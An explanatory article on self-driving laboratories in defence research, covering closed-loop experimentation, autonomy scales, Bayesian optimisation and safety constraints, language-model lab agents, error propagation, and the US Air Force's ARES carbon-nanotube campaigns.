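# Self-driving laboratories in defence research: how they work, how safe they are and how they are governed

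## What is a self-driving laboratory, and what makes its research defence research?

A self-driving laboratory is a system in which software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists use such systems to look for better compounds, proteins and processing conditions. The name comes from self-driving cars, but the idea is older. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a system from 1982 that adjusted its own solvents to separate chemicals, and another from 1988 that adjusted reactions to raise their yield. Defence bodies built some of the early self-driving laboratories in materials research and now fund larger ones.

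### One turn of the cycle

A small campaign at the University of Tokyo shows how the cycle runs. (A campaign is a series of experiments with one goal, one budget and one set of limits.) *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes the campaign, whose goal was to grow well-ordered thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The software could change only the temperature of the heated plate on which each film grew. People set everything else beforehand, including the permitted temperatures (200 to 750 °C in steps of 10 °C), the measure of success and a budget of 18 runs.

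The planner was a language-model agent, a large language model that plans, calls software tools and acts on their results. It chose to start at 600 °C, which it predicted would be close to the best temperature (design). A machine then deposited the film (make), and an X-ray instrument and an electron microscope examined it (test). The software computed the ratio of two X-ray peaks, which indicates how well the atoms have settled into layers (analyse). The ratio was 0.001, so the atoms had effectively not settled into layers.

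The software revised its written account of the process and placed the best temperature below 600 °C. For the second run it picked 700 °C, where the revised account predicted failure, and got a well-ordered film with a ratio of 35.6. On the tenth run it tried 650 °C, again predicting failure, and measured 54.9. The highest value of the campaign, 61.6, came at 670 °C. Takahara and colleagues made only one film at each temperature, and they caution that the small differences between 650 and 690 °C may be run-to-run variation. The campaign therefore identified a good temperature range more securely than a single best temperature.

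Researchers call this repeated sequence of designing, making, testing and analysing a closed loop, because each result shapes the next design. One turn of the loop can include many samples. *Accelerating the Materials Genome Initiative with Self-Driving Labs* (Abolhasani, 2025) describes a platform that made 294 previously unknown dye-like molecules in three turns. The planner can be a language model or another kind of algorithm. An earlier campaign on the same Tokyo equipment used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next experiment from a statistical prediction and its uncertainty.

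### Automated, self-driving and cloud laboratories

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts automation as a self-driving laboratory only when experiments are both selected and interpreted within a closed feedback loop. An automated laboratory, by contrast, carries out steps that people have fixed in advance.

The A-Lab, a robotic facility in Berkeley, California, that mixes, heats and X-rays powders, has run both automated and self-driving campaigns. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used it to heat 1,035 pairs of common starting powders. They set every temperature beforehand using an old rule of thumb, roughly two-thirds of the lower melting point. Only about a quarter of the pairs reacted, which is a useful finding about the rule, but no result changed the next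 experiment, so the campaign was automated and not self-driving. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) reports a campaign in which the same platform served as a self-driving laboratory, searching for better ion-conducting ceramics. The term thus describes how a laboratory runs a particular campaign rather than the equipment it uses.

Whether a laboratory is a cloud laboratory depends on who can send it instructions. Tobias and Wahab use the term only for a remotely controlled service that carries out detailed commands its subscribers send as computer code. At Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the largest commercial examples, subscribers can choose every experiment themselves, and their work is then remote but not self-driving. The Tokyo campaign was self-driving but not run as a cloud service, because members of the team that had built the equipment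 ran the loop on it themselves.

Some projects are both, such as SAMPLE, in which software in a university laboratory chose which variants of an enzyme to try, and robots at Strateos, then a public cloud laboratory, built and tested them. According to Tobias and Wahab, the project searched less than 2% of the possible combinations and found variants that stayed stable at temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the starting enzymes did. Strateos has since closed its public service, but others have opened. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks launched a cloud laboratory in March 2026 with prices from $39 a run. This level of access also raises the question of misuse.

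### How much the software decides

Most scales of laboratory autonomy are modelled on the one engineers use for cars. Tobias and Wahab's version has five levels.

| Level | What software and machines do | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Single tasks, such as dispensing liquids | Everything else | Liquid-handling robot |
| 2. Partial | At least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol | Direct the research and interpret it | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
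| 3. Conditional | Repeated rounds of choosing, running and interpreting experiments | Supply the hypotheses; deal with anomalies | Mobile Robot Chemist |
| 4. High | The same, and revise the hypotheses as results arrive | Supply the first hypotheses, goals and plans | Adam, a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics |
| 5. Full | Plan and run research from a broad goal | Set the broad goal; restock and maintain | None as of 2025 |

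A system that follows a fixed script sits at the bottom of any such scale, however fast it runs. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) gives the example of a robot that changes samples a hundred times a second but has no autonomy, because a script dictates the sequence. Level 3 is the minimum for a self-driving laboratory and, according to Tobias and Wahab, the level of most existing ones. At Level 4, the software begins to set its own sub-goals. The Tokyo system is arguably at Level 4, because people gave it the overall aim but it selected which of its own claims to test at each turn.

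The same level number means different things on different scales. Tobias and Wahab put the A-Lab at Level 4, while Le Houx puts it at Level 5, which Tobias and Wahab say nobody has reached. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) uses Level 3 for cloud laboratories in which people still direct the whole experimental strategy. A claim that a system "operates at Level 4" therefore means little unless it names the scale.

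Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, avoid part of this problem by classifying systems according to what people have to do. In a piecewise system, a person carries results to the software and instructions back to the equipment. In a semi-closed-loop system, the software and equipment communicate directly, but a person still takes some measurements or resets the apparatus. A closed-loop system needs nobody during normal running. A self-motivated system would choose its own scientific objectives, but none existed when they wrote. This scheme is probably more helpful for questions of safety because it shows when a person is present and might notice that something is wrong.

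Self-driving laboratories still need people to choose the goal, the range of permitted experiments and the measure of success, and to load materials and repair equipment. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that even the term "closed-loop" is often used without counting restocking and maintenance. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) ran 352 samples through a version of the A-Lab enclosed in a nitrogen-filled box. Software agents proposed the compositions, and one of the three agents could also change the furnace temperature, but people sealed the samples by hand before each X-ray measurement. Fei and colleagues considered full automation feasible but decided against it because of cost, robustness and flexibility.

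Checking results and recovering from faults also remain largely human work. Walters and colleagues had people verify, in two steps, the software's identification of what each reaction had produced. Fox and Martens observe that experienced technicians routinely handle clogs, precipitates and contamination, which can cause an automated platform to fail. Planning software also makes mistakes. When OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots, it once specified a negative volume of water. According to Scientific American, technicians spotted the error and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume.

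Some designers deliberately keep a person in the loop. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system in which an agent interprets results and selects measurements only after a researcher has approved the campaign and its limits. The agent has no direct access to the instrument.

### What makes the research defence research

Whether an experiment is military depends on who pays for it, what it is for and where it happens, not on anything in the closed loop. These three criteria can give different answers.

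Defence research can be defined by its funder, its purpose or its setting. The funder definition covers anything that a defence ministry, an armed service or a nuclear-weapons agency pays for, including work that any university chemist might do. The purpose definition covers work meant to arm military forces, protect them or otherwise help them operate. The setting definition covers work done inside a weapons laboratory, on a military site or under classification. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) studied how a person at a distance can steer a robot arm to pick up a dropped glass vial. The study counts as defence research by setting because most of them work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, although its subject would interest any laboratory with a robot arm. The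 funder and the setting largely determine whose priorities and security rules apply, but purpose is the better guide to what the results could do.

By purpose, the work falls into three kinds:

- Protective work aims to keep people alive. It covers armour, filters for masks and shelters, and medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, antidotes and other treatments for chemical, biological or radiological attack.
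- Weapons work covers energetic materials (explosives, propellants and pyrotechnics) and the metals, polymers and other materials that go into warheads.
- General science is research that a defence body pays for without a particular weapon or protective device in view. The US Air Force's ARES system, an early self-driving laboratory that grew carbon nanotubes, is an example.

Research on protection, weapons and civilian products overlaps. A light, strong alloy may be used in a helmet, a missile casing or a bicycle. Protective work also depends on knowledge of the threat, because researchers can show that a filter stops a poison only by testing it against that poison or a safer substitute.

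This overlap is called dual use. Export-control law applies the term to goods with both civil and military uses. In research policy, it covers research whose results can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, even if the motive is defensive. In a self-driving laboratory, the problem arises partly because the loop raises or lowers whatever quantity people choose, and much of the equipment and software stays the same when that quantity changes. The laboratory also tends to keep a full record of failed experiments. Walters and colleagues published the outcomes of all 1,000 powder samples that they could analyse, including those that did not react, which is useful to other chemists. A campaign to improve a protective filter would leave a similar record, which would show what substances got through.

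### Why defence users want these systems, and why the setting matters

Self-driving laboratories are attractive partly because researchers often face too many combinations to test them all. The 1,035 pairs in the Berkeley study are all the pairs that 46 powders can form. The same powders would form 15,180 mixtures of three, before anyone varied the proportions, temperature or heating time. Research on explosives, alloys and protective coatings involves similar choices. Software that learns from each result may find a good answer after testing a small part of the range, as SAMPLE did.

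Self-driving laboratories can also keep people away from the sample. Wu and colleagues point out that remote handling lets a person respond to a hazardous fault without physical exposure. When the sample is explosive, toxic or radioactive, this protection would be useful even if the laboratory worked no faster than a human team.

Speed is nonetheless the reason advocates give most often. The Materials Genome Initiative, a US programme that began in 2011, aimed to bring new materials into use in half the time and at half the cost, and Abolhasani argues that manual experiments are still the bottleneck. He suggests that a national network of self-driving laboratories could cut the time to a solution by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This is a projection, and some steps are hard to shorten. In the enclosed A-Lab, dispensing the powders for a sample took about 19 minutes, while a heating cycle took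 21 hours on average. Choosing experiments better reduces the number of heating cycles a project needs, and parallel furnaces help, but neither speeds up the reaction itself.

Faults can be more dangerous in defence research. A dropped vial of battery powder means a lost sample, and a technician ordinarily walks over and picks it up. If the vial holds a sensitive explosive or a nerve agent, picking it up may be the most dangerous step of the day.

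A classified programme gives up some convenient tools and most outside scrutiny, because it could not send its measurements to an ordinary commercial service or publish its failures. The Tokyo agents, by contrast, ran on a commercial model from OpenAI, and Walters and colleagues put their data in a public repository.

Defence laboratories also have treaty duties that a civilian battery laboratory seldom has to consider. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention prohibit the development of such weapons but allow protective research, so whether an experiment is lawful can depend on its purpose. The people in charge need to be able to state that purpose for a whole campaign, including the experiments that software selected while no one was supervising it.

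## How does the laboratory choose, run and interpret its experiments?

Abolhasani divides a self-driving laboratory into five layers:

- The actuation layer is the machinery that dispenses, heats, mixes and moves samples.
- The sensing layer is the set of sensors and analytical instruments that measure the process and the product.
- The control layer is the software that puts the steps in order, coordinates the instruments and enforces limits.
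- The autonomy layer is the software that plans experiments, interprets results and revises the plan.
- The data layer stores the results, their uncertainties and the provenance record, which shows who or what ordered each experiment, how it ran and where its data came from.

A self-driving laboratory differs from an automated one only in having an autonomy layer. That layer depends on the other four, so a mistake in any of them can make its decisions wrong.

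### One command, from plan to instrument and back

In a US Air Force campaign, Chang, Nikolaev and colleagues looked for conditions in which carbon nanotubes grow quickly (*Efficient Closed-loop Maximization of Carbon Nanotube Growth Rate using Bayesian Optimization*, 2020). The planner began each command by choosing values for four quantities: the pressures of two gases, the amount of water vapour and the temperature (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, 2026).

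Wakabayashi and Otsuka set out the steps that such a command should go through. The control layer first checks that the numbers are within the permitted ranges, the equipment is free and its calibration is still valid. It then translates the numbers into instructions for particular instruments and queues the run. Valves and heaters carry out the run, and an instrument measures the result. In the nanotube campaign, the instrument recorded a Raman spectrum, a pattern of scattered laser light, while the tubes grew. Analysis software calculated a growth rate from the spectrum, and the planner used that rate to choose the next four numbers.

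The planner works with requested conditions and a calculated score, and both can differ from reality. A heater may report the requested temperature while the surface of the sample is at a substantially different one, and the gap can change as the equipment ages. The score depends on assumptions in the analysis software, such as which part of a spectrum to use. Wakabayashi and Otsuka therefore recommend storing every result with the requested conditions, any measurements of the actual conditions and the state of calibration.

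### How Bayesian optimisation picks an experiment

Bayesian optimisation suits slow or expensive experiments because it can work with few results. A surrogate model predicts the outcomes of experiments that the laboratory has not yet run. An acquisition function then turns each prediction into a score. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score, adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate model.

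The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that considers many possible curves through the data. For each candidate experiment, it gives a predicted result (the mean, μ) and the uncertainty of that prediction (the standard deviation, σ). The method assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so σ is small near experiments the laboratory has already run, where the curves nearly agree, and large far from them, where the curves diverge.

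The most common score is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, f*. The average covers every outcome that the surrogate model considers possible, and outcomes worse than f* count as zero, because a poor result does not take away the good one already in hand. For a Gaussian process the formula is:

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

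Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from the standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

Suppose the best result so far is 10 and the software has two candidates. Candidate A has μ = 10.5 and σ = 0.5. Its z is 1, so its expected improvement is 0.5 × 0.841 + 0.5 × 0.242, or about 0.54. Candidate B has μ = 9 and σ = 3. Its z is about −0.33, so its expected improvement is −1 × 0.369 + 3 × 0.377, or about 0.76. The software tries B because its expected improvement is higher. A has an 84% chance of beating the current best, compared with 37% for B, but A's gain would probably be small, while B's could be large.

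The nanotube campaign struck this balance with a different score, the upper confidence bound, μ + κσ, in which people choose κ. In the example above, the laboratory would choose B whenever κ is greater than 0.6. How readily a campaign tries uncertain experiments therefore depends partly on a setting that someone chose before it began.

A poor surrogate model can make any of these scores unreliable. An ordinary Gaussian process assumes that results change smoothly, but materials often change abruptly, for example when a film starts to degrade above a certain temperature. Near such a boundary, the model may smooth over the change and underestimate the uncertainty.

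Building physical knowledge into the model can speed up the search. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for a nickel–titanium alloy in which researchers adapted the model's measure of similarity to the way atoms diffuse during heat treatment. Over 50 repeated searches, this version on average came close to the theoretical maximum within about 15 rounds, while the standard version had not reached it after 30. The same approach can produce confident errors where the physical rule does not hold.

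### Taking safety into account

Expected improvement does not account for how bad a failure would be. Every result below f* counts as zero, so a slightly disappointing film and a wrecked furnace have the same effect on the score.

A common remedy is to multiply the score by the estimated probability that the experiment will stay within a limit. If A has a 0.99 probability of being safe and B has 0.60, the choice flips:

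| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted result (μ) | 10.5 | 9 |
| Uncertainty (σ) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Expected improvement | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Probability of being safe | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Weighted score | 0.54 | 0.46 |

This weighting favours safe experiments but does not guarantee that the chosen experiment is safe. If B's uncertainty were 4 instead of 3, its weighted score would be about 0.69 and the system would choose it again, despite its 40% chance of being unsafe. Small risks also add up over a campaign. If each of 100 experiments has an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 63%.

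The software only estimates these probabilities, and it may have to break a limit to learn where it lies. When no candidate yet seems likely enough to satisfy the limits, the method in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) sets aside the main goal and tests wherever success seems most likely. If those tests fail, the estimated probability of success there falls and the search moves elsewhere. Because this method risks failed tests, it is sensible for learning when a coating peels but would be reckless for learning when an explosive detonates.

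A hard limit, by contrast, removes a candidate before the software calculates any score. If the maximum temperature is 200 °C, the search excludes 201 °C, however large the expected improvement would be. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend hard limits for known dangers and instrument ranges, and learned probabilities for boundaries that nobody knows in advance.

Two other methods lie between these. A threshold rejects every candidate whose estimated probability of being safe is below a set value, such as 0.95, which would exclude B however promising it was. "Safe" Bayesian optimisation stays among conditions that the model predicts to be safe with high confidence and extends that region cautiously. Both methods still depend on the model being right, unlike a hard limit, which instead requires someone to know where to set it and the control layer to enforce it. An interlock adds a barrier outside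 the planning software by blocking a dangerous action even if the planner requests it.

### Several goals, parallel runs, noise and stopping

Many projects have more than one goal. An armour designer, for instance, wants a plate that is both strong and light. The simplest approach is to combine the goals into one weighted score, but this means deciding in advance how much strength to give up for each kilogram saved. The alternative is to map the Pareto front, the set of results in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. The software then favours experiments likely to improve on the best trade-offs found so far, and people can choose a compromise after they have seen what is possible. In one campaign that Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe, a self-driving laboratory mapped the trade-off between the conductivity of palladium films and the temperature needed to make them.

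Laboratories that can run several experiments at once need a batch of candidates. Choosing the highest-scoring candidates tends to produce near-copies of one experiment. *Choosing a Suitable Acquisition Function for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares two ways to avoid this. Serial methods pick one candidate at a time. After each pick, they either lower the scores of similar candidates or treat a guessed result as real. Joint methods score the whole batch together. One automated system proposed battery electrolytes in batches of 48.

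Waiting for the slowest experiment in a batch leaves equipment idle, so some planners choose a new experiment whenever a result arrives. A search for laser materials worked this way across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. The planner used plausible values from its surrogate model in place of pending results, which reduced the risk of ordering the same experiment twice. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratories made and tested more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21 top performers.

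Even an exact repeat of an experiment rarely gives the same number. If the surrogate model's noise level is set to zero, the model passes through every point, and random differences appear as real effects. If the level is set too high, the model smooths real effects away. Noise also affects f*, since the highest of many noisy readings is likely to be high partly by chance. A planner that allows for noise may therefore repeat its apparent best experiment, which is often the most efficient way to check the result.

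Campaigns usually stop when the budget runs out, a result reaches a target or improvement levels off. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proposes a more economical rule, under which a laboratory would stop when no remaining experiment was expected to improve the result enough to justify its cost. The rule draws on the "Pandora's box" problem, in which a searcher pays to open each box and must decide when to stop. Because the rule depends on the surrogate model, an overconfident model could lead the laboratory to end a campaign before testing the best region.

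### Orchestration software and simulation

Once the planner has chosen an experiment, orchestration software schedules the instruments, sends them commands and records what they did. *AlabOS* (2024) describes a system in which researchers submit an experiment as a graph of linked tasks. The software reserves the equipment for each task so that two experiments are not assigned the same furnace at the same time. *UniLabOS* (2025) adds a map of the vessels and the routes materials can take between instruments. In *ARES OS 2.0*, Sloan, Waelder and colleagues (2026) release the Air Force ARES project's own package as open-source software.

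Connecting the instruments is often the hardest part. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a far greater challenge than building the hardware. *Toward Self-Driving Laboratory 2.0 for Chemistry and Materials Discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compact systems, which combine pumps, reactors and sensors in one device, from station-based systems, in which robots carry samples between separate instruments. Station-based systems are easier to extend but need more coordination. The A-Lab, for example, has 28 devices of 16 types, and programmers had to write an adapter for each type.

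Common standards reduce this work but leave gaps. SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory equipment, lets an instrument publish a machine-readable list of its commands. Zhu and colleagues point out that it cannot state the hazards of a command, reserve an instrument or report the uncertainty of a result. They propose a protocol in which every measurement would carry its units, a calibration reference and an uncertainty. A planner needs all three to judge how much weight to give a reading. The protocol is only a design so far, and they have not tested its benefits.

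Some laboratories also simulate each command before running it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that keeps a digital twin of a liquid-handling robot. A digital twin is a software model that is continually updated to match the real equipment. VERID copies the twin's current state, runs the proposed commands on the copy and blocks them if they fail. This check is useful because correct code can still include an impossible step, such as drawing liquid from a well that an earlier step has emptied.

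In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move and the agent switched to seven tips. After a communication failure, the system used its stored state to resume from the point of the fault without repeating the finished samples.

The simulator tracks volumes, positions and time, but it does not predict how a liquid will mix or cling to plastic. Commands can therefore pass the simulation and run without errors, yet produce wrong results.

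### What language-model agents add

Bayesian optimisation needs a list of variables, their limits and a numerical score. Language-model agents can help with the steps before and after the optimisation. Abolhasani notes that they can read scientific papers and turn a researcher's request into structured limits for the search. They can also write protocols and deal with measurements that standard analysis software cannot handle.

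*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tests an agent that writes protocols for orchestration software called EOS. A scientist describes the experiment in ordinary language, and the agent drafts a graph of tasks. EOS checks that the devices exist, that the tasks have no circular dependencies and that the quantities and units are within range. It returns all the errors together, and the agent revises the draft. The user must approve any action that would change something in the laboratory.

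In simulated laboratories, the agent produced a correct protocol at the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%). One of the two failures was a missing line of code. In the other, the agent mixed colours without first fetching a beaker. Each step in that protocol was valid in itself, so a range check would not necessarily detect the error, although it would catch an impossible quantity such as a negative volume.

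In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) gave an agent the narrower job of analysing 203 optical spectra from an earlier campaign on gallium oxide films. A fixed program had calculated a measure of film quality for 183 of the spectra and failed on the other 20. The agent could adjust a few of the program's settings, up to three times for each spectrum, but could not change the data or invent a number. It accepted all 183 existing values, obtained values for 16 of the failures and reported no value for the other 4.

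Declining to give a number is valuable, because a made-up value would have gone straight into the planner's data. The evidence for the 16 repairs is weaker, because in 13 of them the agent slightly relaxed the required quality of fit and then judged for itself whether the new fit was good enough. Wakabayashi and Ogawa also acknowledge that the test does not show whether an agent can recognise an analysis that finishes normally but gives a wrong value. In a self-driving laboratory this is the more dangerous failure, because nothing stops the loop from continuing with the wrong value.

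Language models also make errors that a conventional optimiser does not. An optimiser can only return a point within the range that people have given it, but a language model can propose a plausible plan that is impossible, unsafe or based on an invented fact. It may also be poorly prepared for failures. According to *LabRobFail* (2026), current laboratory agents learn largely from successful runs and see too few of the ways an experiment can go wrong.

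*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a language model propose actions and that conventional software check and execute them. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* follows the same principle, working within limits that a researcher has approved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) attributes much of an agent's apparent autonomy to reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and specialised error handling.

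### How an error spreads through the loop

Errors in the actuation layer can be consistent enough to be mistaken for real results. In another VERID test, a robot was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each of 11 steps. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced it by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. Over ten steps, this would leave the dye roughly 30 to 60 times weaker than at the start, instead of about 1,000 times. The agent gave poor mixing as the likely cause. A human operator watched video of the wells and found that dense dye was settling at the bottom, where the robot drew its liquid, and that some pipette tips were pressing against the floor of the well. Raising the tips and mixing vertically brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

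Repeating a measurement does not remove this kind of error. In the test with the trough, the only correct one of the eight pipette channels appeared to be faulty because its readings were much lower than the rest. The other seven tips had picked up a film of concentrated dye while mixing, which added about 41% to what they delivered. The agent discovered this by changing which tip stayed dry, and the low reading moved to the new dry tip. More repeats would only have confirmed that seven channels agreed. Delley and colleagues used harmless dyes and water, so their work shows that an agent can diagnose such faults in simple liquids, but not how well it would do with more complicated samples.

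The effect of a fault in the sensing layer depends on its pattern. If a thermometer always reads 15 °C too low, the planner can still find the best setting for that furnace. But the recorded temperature will be wrong, so another laboratory that copies it will get a different material. The same error also shifts hard limits, so a furnace limited to 200 °C could reach 215 °C without breaking any rule in the software. This is a good reason to give an interlock its own sensor.

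A measurement error that inflates the results for some samples does more harm in a self-driving laboratory than in a fixed survey. If a sensor read too high on thick films, for example, a fixed survey would have wrong results only for those films. A self-driving laboratory would treat the inflated readings as its best results and make more thick films. Each new reading would contain the same error, so the surrogate model would assign less and less uncertainty to a wrong prediction.

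The false record would also make promising candidates look worthless. In the earlier example, candidate A had an expected improvement of 0.54 when the best result was 10. If a faulty reading raised that best result to 12 and the predictions for A stayed the same, its expected improvement would fall to about 0.0002. The system would almost certainly never test A, although A had an 84% chance of beating the true best result. The loop amplifies the error because it uses each result to choose the next experiment, and it may never collect the measurements that would expose the mistake.

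Instruments drift, chemicals age and new batches differ from old ones, so the same experiment can give different results on Monday and Friday. The surrogate model may then fit that difference as an effect of temperature or composition. Control software can cause similar errors if it sends a sample to the wrong instrument or attaches a result to the wrong run.

Mistakes in the data layer can hide all of these. Planners often give a failed experiment the worst valid score so far, so that the search avoids similar conditions. This makes sense if the material did not form, but if the cause was a broken connection to the instrument, the planner will avoid conditions that may be good. Wakabayashi and Otsuka therefore advise laboratories to record separately whether the synthesis, the measurement, the analysis or the communication failed, and whether an interlock or a person stopped the run. Other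 causes may never be recorded. Maffettone and colleagues give the examples of humidity and batch numbers, which a laboratory may not log until a researcher notices that they matter.

The main defence against drift is to measure a known reference sample at intervals and to stop or recalibrate when the result changes. These measurements use up runs that could have gone to new candidates, and a planner that selects experiments only by expected improvement will not include them, so people have to schedule them. Statistical models can also give less weight to old data or test for sudden changes, but Wakabayashi and Otsuka found few systematic demonstrations of such methods in working materials laboratories.

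## What have defence laboratories done with closed-loop experiments?

Defence bodies have run or paid for closed-loop campaigns on carbon nanotubes, printed plastics, thin metal films and alloys. The best documented system is ARES, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory uses to grow nanotubes. The laboratory's staff have published results from it over many years, so readers can see what changed when the same apparatus was given a new planner or goal.

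### The first ARES campaign

The Air Force Research Laboratory dates the ARES project to 2010. In its early years ARES was an automated laboratory, and its name stood for Adaptive Rapid Experimentation and Spectroscopy. Adorno, an Air Force captain, wrote planning software for it as a master's thesis while the staff were still looking for ways to make the automated equipment autonomous. ARES later came to stand for Autonomous Research System.

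Carbon nanotubes are hollow cylinders of carbon about a nanometre wide. They are strong and light and conduct heat and electricity well, so the Air Force saw possible uses in aircraft wings, wiring and ballistic protection. But they were difficult to make to order. After two decades of research, nobody understood the process well enough to control how the tubes start and grow.

ARES runs each experiment on a silicon pillar about 10 micrometres tall. Hundreds of these pillars, each coated with a catalyst, stand on one chip in a vacuum chamber. A laser heats a single pillar, a carbon-bearing gas flows in, and nanotubes grow. ARES reads the pillar's temperature from one part of the Raman spectrum of the scattered laser light, and another part grows stronger as nanotubes form. Chang and colleagues describe how ARES records a spectrum about every five seconds for roughly five minutes. The nanotube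 signal rises along an S-shaped curve, and the software calculates the growth rate from the steep middle part. The pillar heats almost instantly because it is so small, and the next experiment needs only a fresh pillar.

The first planner used a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the growth rate under untried conditions. It then used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters promising sets of conditions, to search for those most likely to give the rate people had asked for. According to *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020), a review of the wider field, the random forest started from 84 experiments that experts had defined.

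ARES then ran more than 600 experiments on its own, at up to 100 a day. *Disrupting the research process*, the laboratory's own account by Novobilski, gives these figures and puts a conventional team's output at one or two experiments a day. Nikolaev and colleagues reported the campaign in 2016.

The results varied widely at first and then approached the target. Maruyama, Decker and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Experimentation Applied to Carbon Nanotube Synthesis*, report that the accumulated error began to fall steadily after about 50 experiments. Three years later, Chang and colleagues wrote that the planner reached its target only after more than 500 experiments. ARES may have started improving long before it became accurate, or the two figures may come from different runs.

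In this campaign, ARES learned to grow nanotubes at a requested rate. This was an achievement for a process with so many interacting variables, but the campaign did not produce a new material or explain why some conditions worked. The planner contributed little to the hundredfold increase in experiments per day, which came from the tiny pillars, the laser and the automatic gas controls. This equipment would have run a fixed list of experiments just as quickly.

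People chose the goal, made the chips and interpreted the findings. In AFCEA's *Scientists Pick AI for Lab Partner*, the project's leader, Benji Maruyama, says it is the human researcher's job to define the problem and turn the results into scientific understanding. He also recalls a visiting professor who used ARES to complete "a dissertation's worth of experiments" in three days.

### A new planner, then a scientific question

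For their 2020 campaigns, Chang and colleagues replaced the first planner with Bayesian optimisation and aimed for the highest possible growth rate instead of a chosen one. Beforehand, they compared several surrogate models and scores on a simulation fitted to the earlier study's data, so that they didn't use up any pillars.

The team ran the real search twice. The first campaign began with 25 experiments that people had selected because similar conditions were known to work, and the second with 48 drawn at random. The planner then chose 105 more experiments in the first campaign and 104 in the second. In both, the growth rate rose to as much as eight times that of the starting experiments and levelled off after about 100 experiments, or roughly eight hours of running. The team describes this as five times faster than the first planner, but acknowledges that the comparison is not exact because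 one planner aimed for a target and the other for a maximum.

The two campaigns settled on different conditions, one about 200 °C cooler than the other, with far less water vapour and about half the pressure of carbon-bearing gas. Yet the growth rates and tube diameters were similar. Chang and colleagues count the discovery of more than one optimum among their main outcomes. The finding also shows the risk of relying on a single campaign, because a laboratory that had run only one of these searches would have seen the results level off and could reasonably have concluded that it had found the best conditions.

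The Air Force team has since used ARES to test its hypothesis that the metal catalyst is most active when the metal and its oxide are in equilibrium. In the study, described in *Autonomous Experimentation and Self-Driving Labs for Materials Synthesis Using Deposition Techniques* (Maruyama, Takeuchi and Hattrick-Simpers, 2025), ARES varied the temperature across a 500 °C range and the ratio of oxidising to reducing gases by eight to ten orders of magnitude. The catalyst was most active where the team had predicted.

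Maruyama and colleagues consider testing a hypothesis a better use of a self-driving laboratory than maximising a number. The best settings for one reactor may be useless in another, but an explanation can carry over to larger reactors and related materials. People supplied the hypothesis here, though, and the machine tested it over a range that would have been very laborious to cover by hand.

### From one apparatus to shared software

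The Air Force turned the software behind ARES into a general package, ARES OS, which connects to instruments, analysis programs and planners through plug-ins. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it has been free to download since autumn 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory listed Sandia National Laboratories, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Glasgow among the organisations evaluating it, but the list does not show how many adopted it.

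Version 2.0, released in April 2026, separates the parts further. Sloan and colleagues explain that each module exchanges messages with the core program in a common format, so a laboratory can write its instrument control in one programming language and its planner in another. The core program supplies the user interface and manages the data.

The first new application was 3D printing. An Air Force system printed a short line, photographed its leading end and scored how well the shape matched a target, where 1 was a perfect match. It then chose new settings and printed another line. In one test, the researchers deliberately misaligned the printer and let the planner control the printing speed, the delay before the nozzle moved, and the position corrections in two directions. The score rose from about 0.34 in the early prints to about 0.94 within 100 prints. Printing one line is a small task,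 but a printed object consists of hundreds or thousands of them, and anyone with a new ink has to find the settings again. The free download included the printing application, with instructions for machines costing $250 to $300.

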